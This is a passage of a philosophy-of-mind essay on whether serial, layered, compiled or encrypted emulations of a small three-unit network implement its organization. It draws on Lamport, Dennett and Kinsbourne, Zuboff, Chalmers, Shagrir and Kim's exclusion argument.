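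Many neurons are active at every instant within the period, whereas the processor works on one unit at a time. A critic could still object that this difference matters, but the unity of experience does not explain why it should. The person experiences the sight and the thud together even though the brain handles them at different times.

### Order without a clock

In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, Lamport (1978) defines an order for events in separate processes that send one another messages. One event "happened before" another if it came earlier in the same process, if it was the sending of a message and the other was its receipt, or if a chain of such links connects them. If neither event happened before the other, neither could have affected the other, and Lamport calls them concurrent. All the events can always be put in a single sequence that respects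 these relations, but there is usually more than one such sequence, and each is equally correct.

If each unit in the three-unit network is a process, the three updates at a pulse are concurrent, because each uses only values from before the pulse. They can therefore happen in any of six orders, which gives 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) possible sequences over ten pulses. The double-buffered emulator computes its new values in one of these sequences. The in-place program follows none of them, because A's new value affects C within the same pulse.

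But Lamport also counts successive events in one process as ordered, and in the emulator a single processor performs all the updates. Microstep 1 therefore happened before microstep 2, although the matching updates in the network have no order. Under his definition, the emulator keeps every ordering in the network and adds others. No information passes between A, B and C through the added orderings. Someone who objects to them must hold that a mind needs some events that could not have affected one another, in addition to the dependences between its events.

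Special relativity raises a different difficulty for strict simultaneity. Two events can be simultaneous for one observer but not for another who is moving relative to the first, if light could not have travelled from one event to the other. Light takes half a nanosecond to cross a 15-centimetre brain, so observers can disagree about the order of two firings on opposite sides that are less than half a nanosecond apart. There is then no absolute fact about whether the firings happened at exactly the same time.

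This rules out absolute simultaneity as a condition on minds, but it does not make the emulator's updates simultaneous. If its microsteps are a nanosecond apart on a chip one centimetre wide, light can cross the chip about 30 times between them, so every observer will agree on their order. A critic can also avoid the difficulty by requiring simultaneity only as measured by a clock at rest beside the brain, which is consistent with relativity but is refuted by the delays in the brain.

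### The time of an experience and the time it represents

Dennett and Kinsbourne explain how brain events that happen at different times can still represent things as simultaneous, and how representations can arrive in a different order from the one they represent. They compare the brain to the British Empire before the telegraph. British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans on 8 January 1815, fifteen days after the signing of a truce in Belgium. A commander in Calcutta might have heard about the battle first, but he would have known from the dates on the letters that the truce came earlier.

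An experiment by Kolers and von Grünau suggests that perception works in a similar way. They briefly showed people two spots of different colours, one after the other in slightly different places. People saw a single spot that moved and changed colour halfway. The brain could not have produced the change before it registered the second colour, yet the change seemed to happen before the spot reached the second position. In another experiment, researchers tapped people five times on the wrist, twice near the elbow and three times on the upper arm. The taps felt like a small animal hopping up the arm at regular intervals. When the researchers tapped only the wrist, people felt all five taps there.

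Each of Nehaniv's units has a counter that shows its neighbours which step its state belongs to. In the double-buffered emulator, a value's place in memory shows which step it belongs to. The new values in A\* and C\* belong to the same step of the network even though the processor computed one before the other.

Dennett and Kinsbourne go further and deny that there is a single, definitive stream of consciousness. Someone who is certain that experience is unified at each moment will reject that claim, but the experiments do not depend on it. They show that the timing of what a person experiences can differ from the timing of the brain events that produce the experience, so the unity of an experienced moment is not evidence that its causes were simultaneous.

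### How far a brain can be spread out

In Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain*, scientists keep a young man's brain in a bath and give him pleasant experiences by making its neurons fire in the right patterns. A watchman accidentally splits the brain in two. The scientists consider joining the halves with wires, but signals would take slightly longer to cross, which would disturb the pattern. Instead, they fit each half with a device that supplies the impulses that half would have received from the other. Since neither half now affects the other, they see no need to run both on the same day. Ten centuries later, each neuron is kept in a separate bath with its own attendant.

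At each stage, a character named Cassander warns that experience might depend on the condition the scientists are giving up, whether closeness, causal connection, synchronization or spatial arrangement. The others reply that none of these changes could make a difference inside the neurons. Yet the later attendants assume that the neurons must fire in the right order, and one of them, Spoilar, realizes that they are not entitled to. If none of Cassander's conditions matters, one neuron of each type firing once would be enough for every possible experience, and such firings already happen in ordinary heads. But then anyone's experiences, including those on which scientists based their knowledge of the brain, could occur without the world they seem to reveal.

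The weak point, as Maudlin noted, is the loss of causal connection. If the scientists had kept the connection, they would have had to keep the order too, because each half would need signals that the other had already produced. They could still have run the brain slowly. The left half could run for one millisecond and stop while the scientists stored its outgoing signals. The right half could do the same the next day, with each half using the signals from the other's previous millisecond. One second of activity would take about five and a half years. The delay in the wires would no longer matter, because neither half would run again until the signals it needed had arrived.

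The slow brain would be a serial emulation made of living tissue. Its parts would never be active together and could be in different cities, but each would still affect the others in the right order. Spoilar's conclusion does not follow, because a neuron that fires once in someone else's head does not respond to anything in this brain. Anyone who denies that the slow brain has experiences needs another reason, such as its speed or its interruptions.

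### Speed and continuity

Dennett and Kinsbourne recognize that a brain must process some information by a deadline. An accurate record that someone launched a missile at 6:04 a.m. is useless for defence if it arrives too late. Timing can also determine what a person perceives, since the order of two film frames may be all that distinguishes a spot moving left from one moving right. An emulator that takes 28 hours per sweep would miss every such deadline in an ordinary room.

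These deadlines depend on the surroundings, though, and the emulator would meet them in a simulated room that ran equally slowly. To deny that the emulator has experiences even then, a critic must claim that experience depends on how much physical time a process takes, regardless of its surroundings.

Standard models of digital computation cannot represent such a claim because, like CSAs, they ignore how long each step lasts. Campero and colleagues quote some questions from Shiller about the consequences. If someone pauses a computation midway through an experience for 1,000 years, does the experience last the whole time, or does the subject feel nothing? If a machine's clock ticks once in a thousand years, does its experience come and go? A functionalist can say that the subject would not notice a pause, because every cell and the counter would be unchanged afterwards. This explains what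 the subject would later report, but not whether the subject experienced anything during the pause.

Campero and colleagues also discuss real-time computing, in which correct timing can be part of the task. If minds are like this, functionalists could add durations to their account of organization. Campero and colleagues treat this as an enrichment of functionalism, like requirements about parallelism, although the enriched account would no longer be independent of the physical medium. The 28-hour sweep would then fail the duration requirement, but so would a parallel network with an equally slow clock, while a serial emulator of a small network could meet it. Supporters of such a requirement would still have to say which durations matter and why, but the replies about simultaneity do not show that none do.

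Another proposed requirement is continuity in time. Seth argued in 2025 that computation leaves out the continuous time in which brains work, as did Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru in a separate paper that year. *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* describes a long-standing disagreement over continuity between researchers who compare the brain to a Turing machine and others who think that cognition is essentially continuous and depends on rates of change. A neuron's voltage changes smoothly and can reach its threshold at any moment, whereas a digital emulator has values only at successive steps.

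Shorter steps make the emulator more accurate. If each sweep represented a tenth of a millisecond instead of a full millisecond, emulating one second of brain activity would take 32 years at 10⁹ operations a second. With short enough steps, the remaining error could be smaller than the random noise in real neurons, and a functionalist would say that the error then makes no difference to how the neurons interact. A defender of continuity can reply that even a close approximation to a continuous process is made up of separate steps. Signal delays in the brain do not refute this view, since delayed signals can also vary continuously, and neither relativity nor Lamport's ordering bears on it. But the three-unit network does not meet the demand for continuity either, because its units have defined states only from one pulse to the next. An analogue circuit might meet it, but a digital parallel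 network would fail to, just as its serial emulation does.

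## Emulators running inside emulators

The emulator described so far runs directly on a processor, but programmers often put other programs in between. An interpreter reads another program's instructions and carries them out one at a time. A virtual machine behaves like a complete computer, with a simulated processor and memory. The three-unit network could therefore run in an emulator, the emulator in an interpreter, the interpreter in a virtual machine, and the virtual machine on a real processor. Someone who accepts that each layer implements the one above it still needs an argument that the processor implements the network.

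### Why implementation carries down the chain

Chalmers remarks that a machine can implement a program indirectly, by implementing another program that implements it in turn. He treats this as common knowledge and gives no proof, but most of a proof follows from his definition. Whenever the emulator is at the start of a sweep and its main cells hold 100, they hold 001 six microsteps later. Suppose that whenever an interpreter's memory represents a state of the emulator, it goes on to represent the emulator's next state. The two mappings can then be combined, so that the interpreter's memory is read as a state of the emulator and that state as a state of the network. If the combined reading is 100, it becomes 001 after the interpreter works through six steps of the emulator. The same argument covers any number of further layers. A, B and C also still have separate regions, provided that each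 cell of the emulator has its own region in the interpreter's memory.

For the argument to work, each mapping must hold for every state the layer above relies on. An interpreter can mishandle 248 of the emulator's states, but it must correctly handle the 136 that can occur when the emulator runs. If it only replayed a recording of the emulator alternating between 100 and 001, it would match 12 of those 136, and the argument would fail at that layer even if every other layer worked perfectly.

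People sometimes argue for the same conclusion from universality, the fact that one general-purpose computer can simulate any other. In a LessWrong discussion, *Shawn Mikula on brain preservation protocols and extensions*, a commenter argues that if some unusual computer could reproduce the causal structure of neural interactions, a von Neumann machine could too, by simulating that computer. Someone points out in reply that universality does not logically imply functionalism. Universality also doesn't establish the commenter's claim about causal structure, because it guarantees only that the simulating machine can compute the same results. The claim needs the stronger premise that the simulation implements the unusual computer state by state.

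Each extra layer multiplies the running time. If each layer takes six microsteps to carry out one step of the layer above, three layers take 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 microsteps for each step of the network, and ten layers take about 60 million. At 10⁹ microsteps a second, a processor would run the network at 4.6 million steps a second through three layers but at only about 17 through ten. The joint mapping also applies less often, because the counters of all three layers are at their starting positions only once in 216 microsteps. Memory use need not grow as quickly. The emulator already changes one unit's cell at a time, so an interpreter can overwrite that cell in place without a second set of buffers.

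Someone who accepts the emulator on a bare processor but rejects it inside an interpreter has to explain what the interpreter destroys. The interpreter lengthens the path from A to B, but that path already ran through shared parts. Someone who objects to serial processing itself has a different problem, because the underlying hardware might be parallel. Engineers could build a large network whose units all update together, use it to simulate a serial processor, and run the three-unit emulator on that processor. Every unit in the large network would have its own wires, but A, B and C would still take turns. A critic who requires separate channels would have to look for them between the parts that correspond to A, B and C, because the design of the physical hardware alone would not show whether those channels exist.

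### Compilers that remove a unit

A compiler translates a program into the processor's own instructions before it runs, so no interpreter is needed. An optimizing compiler also rewrites the program to make it faster or smaller. Its designers normally promise only that the rewritten program will produce the same output, which is much less than the argument for chains requires.

Suppose the network's only output is a lamp that shows the state of C. After one pulse, B always equals the previous value of A AND C, so a compiler could fuse B's rule with the rules that use it. The new program has cells for A and C and two more for their previous values, with a register, T, for temporary results:

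1. T := old A AND old C
2. old A := A, then old C := C
3. A := T OR old C
4. C := old A XOR T

To start at 010, someone sets both old cells to 1. The program then runs as follows.

| Completed sweeps | A | C | Old A | Old C | Matching network state (ABC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 010 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 101 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 111 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 110 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
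| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 001 |

No memory cell holds B, which is on exactly when both old cells hold 1. The program computes this AND only when it needs the answer. The two old cells form a region separate from the cells for A and C. Someone can switch B on by setting both to 1 at the start of a sweep, and all eight of the network's transitions hold. The program therefore meets Chalmers's definition, although one of its regions is made of two cells. Anderson and Piccinini's limit on extra information would exclude it, because the two old cells record which of three ways B came to be off.

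Other optimizations remove more. If the program takes no input and always starts at 010, a compiler can work out the whole run in advance and replace the program with instructions to switch the lamp off, on, on, off, and then off and on alternately. The result is only a recording, and nothing in it corresponds to A or B. Compilers also delete calculations whose results the program never uses. If the network had a fourth unit that received signals and sent none, the compiled program could omit it without affecting the lamp.

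One can't tell from the original program which of these has happened. Two people could compile the same brain emulation with different settings and get programs that behave identically, only one of which has the brain's organization. Chalmers can accept this, since he denies that behaviour determines organization, but it means that a claim about an emulation's organization has to be about the instructions the processor actually executes.

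### Layers that vanish during a run

With a just-in-time compiler, an interpreter carries out a program's instructions at first. While the program is running, the compiler translates the parts that have run many times into processor instructions, which the processor then executes directly. The network's emulator could therefore start a run on an interpreter and finish it without one.

If the translation keeps a place for each unit and all eight transitions, the machine implements the network before and after the switch from interpreter to translated code, and only the interpreter's automaton disappears. Someone who thinks the extra layer affects experience would have to say that an emulated person's experience changes at the switch, although the person would report no change. The value of A may also move from the interpreter's memory to a register, which matters more on a strict reading of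 the region clause.

Just-in-time compilers can also act on guesses about what a program will do next. While the network alternates between 100 and 001, B stays off, and A and C exchange values. A compiler could detect this pattern and produce a short routine that exchanges A and C, with a test that returns control to the interpreter if the cells hold anything else. If someone switches B on, the test detects it and the interpreter computes the correct successor. Until then, the interpreter is idle machinery like Olympia's, though here the idleness results from an ordinary attempt to save time.

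### Encrypted emulation

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. A simple cipher can do part of this. It assigns A and B a secret key bit each and stores each unit's state XORed with its key bit. When the processor XORs the two stored bits, it gets A XOR B encrypted with the XOR of the two key bits, so it has applied C's rule without revealing the state of any unit. This cipher does not work for AND or OR, which the other two rules need. Fully homomorphic schemes can perform both XOR and AND, and therefore any rule built from them, by turning each bit into a much longer block of data that includes random noise. Many different blocks represent 1 and many others represent 0, and without the key there is no practical way to tell which is which.

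An encrypted emulator keeps one block for each unit and sweeps through the units as before. Aaronson has discussed a brain simulation of this kind. Someone who inspected the emulator's memory would see what looked like noise and might doubt that it contained any organization.

The encrypted emulation nevertheless appears to meet Chalmers's definition. Each unit has its own region of memory, decryption supplies the mapping, and all eight transitions hold whatever the starting state. The mapping exists whether or not anyone can apply it, so destroying the key would hide the units' states without changing anything in the machine, including how the units depend on one another. In a public-key scheme, anyone can encrypt but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt. A stranger could therefore put an encrypted 1 in B's block and switch B on, with the usual effects on A and C, without being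 able to find out whether B was already on.

Unlike the table for the watch and switch, the decryption rule does not supply the computation that the machine is supposed to perform, because it contains nothing about the network. The same key would decrypt an emulation of any other network, and its length does not depend on how long the machine runs. If the key could contain a fresh bit for every unit at every step, one could choose a key that decrypts any stored data, even the states of a rock, into any run.

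Requiring a simple mapping gives a less definite answer, because a mapping can be simple to apply but practically impossible to discover. Someone who has the key can decrypt a block quickly, yet finding the key by trial could take longer than the age of the universe. If a mind depends on organization that an investigator could recognize, encryption removes the mind. But then two machines whose units affect one another in the same way could differ in experience because one machine's states are encrypted.

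Encryption also prevents some of the shortcuts that let the ordinary emulator skip computations. The processor can't skip a unit whose inputs haven't changed, because it can't read those inputs, so it has to compute every unit in every sweep. In this respect the encrypted emulator is one of the most complete, even though its states are the hardest to find.

### Two networks on one processor

A processor can also divide its time between networks. Suppose it has one set of cells for A, B and C, starting at 010, and another for X, Y and Z, which follow the same rules and start at 100. If it alternates between them, it completes a sweep of each in 12 microsteps, and the cells then hold 101 and 001. Changing A affects B and C but never X, Y or Z.

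If the two networks were complex enough, Chalmers would expect two minds, as he does for the person and the marks on paper in the Chinese room. By the same reasoning, if an interpreter were complex enough to have a mind, that mind would not also belong to the program it ran.

The interleaved networks also bear on the objection that a shared processor gives every emulation the same hub-and-spoke structure. All six units use that hub, but they form two separate groups. Something other than the shared parts must make A, B and C a group, and the obvious candidate is that they depend on one another and not on X, Y or Z. A critic can still require separate channels within each group, but we cannot identify the groups from the bus alone.

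The machine also implements a six-element automaton that includes both networks. If each network were complex enough for a mind, one could ask whether the combined automaton had a third mind. Chalmers's definition of implementation does not exclude this, since it covers when a machine has an automaton's organization but not which automata are sufficient for minds. He could answer that an automaton whose halves do not interact is not sufficient for a mind, but that would add to the definition.

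Shagrir describes a harder case, in which two automata share the same states of the same parts at the same time. His basic device receives two voltages. It outputs more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 otherwise. The table gives typical values. A 1 can stand for either a voltage above 5 or a voltage above 2.5.

| Inputs | Output | If 1 means above 5 volts | If 1 means above 2.5 volts |
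|---|---|---|---|
| 1 V and 1 V | 1 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 1 V and 3 V | 3 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 3 V and 3 V | 3 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 1 V and 7 V | 3 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 3 V and 7 V | 3 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 7 V and 7 V | 7 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The device is an AND gate at the higher threshold and an OR gate at the lower one. Both readings are natural and hold for every input, so requiring strong conditionals rules out neither. Shagrir combines such devices into circuits and argues that one system could implement both an automaton sufficient for a mind and another equally complex automaton. Another of his devices is an AND gate at both thresholds but can be in different states under the two readings. He imagines a system built on this principle that has two minds, one experiencing a wholly red ball and the other a wholly blue one.

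Three voltage ranges cannot support every device Shagrir describes. One is supposed to be XOR at the higher threshold and NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1, at the lower one. If its inputs are 3 and 7 volts, XOR requires an output above 5 volts and NAND requires one below 2.5, so no such device is possible. For the same reason, no device can be XOR under both readings, so three ranges cannot support two copies of the running network. Four ranges could, because they can carry two independent bits, but one of the readings would then have to group ranges that are not adjacent. Shagrir mentions devices with a larger number of stable states, so his general conclusion can still hold, though with less natural mappings than his first example suggests.

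Further restrictions on implementation do not easily exclude such systems. Matthias Scheutz proposed using an established theory to fix the physical states and comparing an automaton with the most detailed one those states support. Shagrir replies that his device's full three-valued behaviour still guarantees both the AND gate and the OR gate. One could assign a mind only to the most detailed automaton, but Shagrir objects that a person would then no longer have a mind if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

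Connecting the device to a body doesn't settle which computation it performs either. If an arm moves only when the output is above 2.5 volts, the lower threshold seems to be the right one. But a different arm might move slightly at 3 volts and vigorously at 7, and then either threshold would match a way of classifying its movements. If one instead specifies inputs and outputs in physical terms, a robot with metal arms can never implement the same automaton as a person. Gualtiero Piccinini suggests looking at how a computing mechanism interacts with its surroundings. Shagrir thinks this may identify the relevant computation, but it gives up the claim that the automaton alone is sufficient for a mind.

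Shagrir's *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012) draws three objections to Chalmers from these cases. They raise problems about what such minds could know, undermine the idea that minds depend on their physical basis, and cast doubt on computation as a foundation for the science of the mind. Shagrir says the additional minds would be deluded and would have no effects of their own. A mind that decided to raise an arm might find that the other automaton controlled the arm.

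Chalmers accepts that there are multiple minds, each belonging to a system together with an automaton. The experiences of red and blue then do not contradict each other, because no single subject has both. But his view does not explain how a person could know that theirs was the mind whose decisions moved the body. Two interleaved programs need not raise this problem, because each could control its own robot, whereas Shagrir's two automata have to share every voltage.

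### Whether a virtual machine causes anything

The charge that a mind has no effects extends beyond Shagrir's devices. Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley defend a form of functionalism based on virtual machines, which they regard as networks of real, causally interacting processes. Many such processes can run at once and at different speeds, as when a computer handles its screen, files and network connections. Sloman and Chrisley contrast their view with a simpler functionalism that assigns a whole system one state at a time.

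Ordinary causal explanations often refer to virtual machines. If a mail program rejects a message because a user has filled their storage quota, deleting files will fix the problem, wherever the computer stores them. Likewise, switching on the emulator's A can switch on B, whether A's value is stored in one memory cell, in several cells beneath an interpreter, or in an encrypted block. These explanations support predictions and interventions. They apply even on a one-processor computer, where processes that seem to run at once take turns.

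The exclusion objection, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed against nonreductive views of the mind, threatens this account. Suppose A and C are on and B comes on. The voltages in the hardware are already sufficient to produce the voltages that make up B's new state. If "A is on" describes something over and above those voltages, it appears to cause nothing, unless every change in the machine has two complete causes. The same reasoning applies to the interpreter and the virtual machine in between, so the hardware is the only cause.

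A defender can deny that the hardware and A are competing causes. On any particular occasion, A's being on may consist in certain voltages, in which case they are one cause under two descriptions. A defender can also argue that the simpler description identifies what makes the difference. In the encrypted emulator, many blocks stand for 1. Replacing one of them with another would leave B's next state unchanged, while replacing it with a block that stands for 0 could change it. The exact bits help explain which bits follow, but B came on because A and C were on.

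If the exclusion objection succeeds against virtual units, it is hard to limit it to them. A neuron fires when charged particles pass through channels in its membrane, and the positions and charges of those particles are sufficient for what happens next. The same reasoning applies to the parallel network's units, which consist of transistors whose behavior depends on electrons. Neurons and parallel circuits would then have no more causal power than the emulator's units. The objection would also threaten functionalism about brains, since the functional role of a pain does not add a force to those the particles exert.

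Wholes can have powers that none of their parts has, and this is true of memory cells as well as neurons. A table can hold up a lamp that no single molecule could support, and a memory cell can change the voltage on a bus as no single electron could. So a critic can't exempt neurons from exclusion just because a neuron is a whole made of those particles while a virtual unit seems to be a role that the hardware plays. The remaining difference is that a neuron contains most of the mechanism for its own response, whereas the cell for B needs a processor that also serves A and C. A critic who appeals to this difference is relying on the shared processor, and exclusion adds nothing to the case against the virtual unit.
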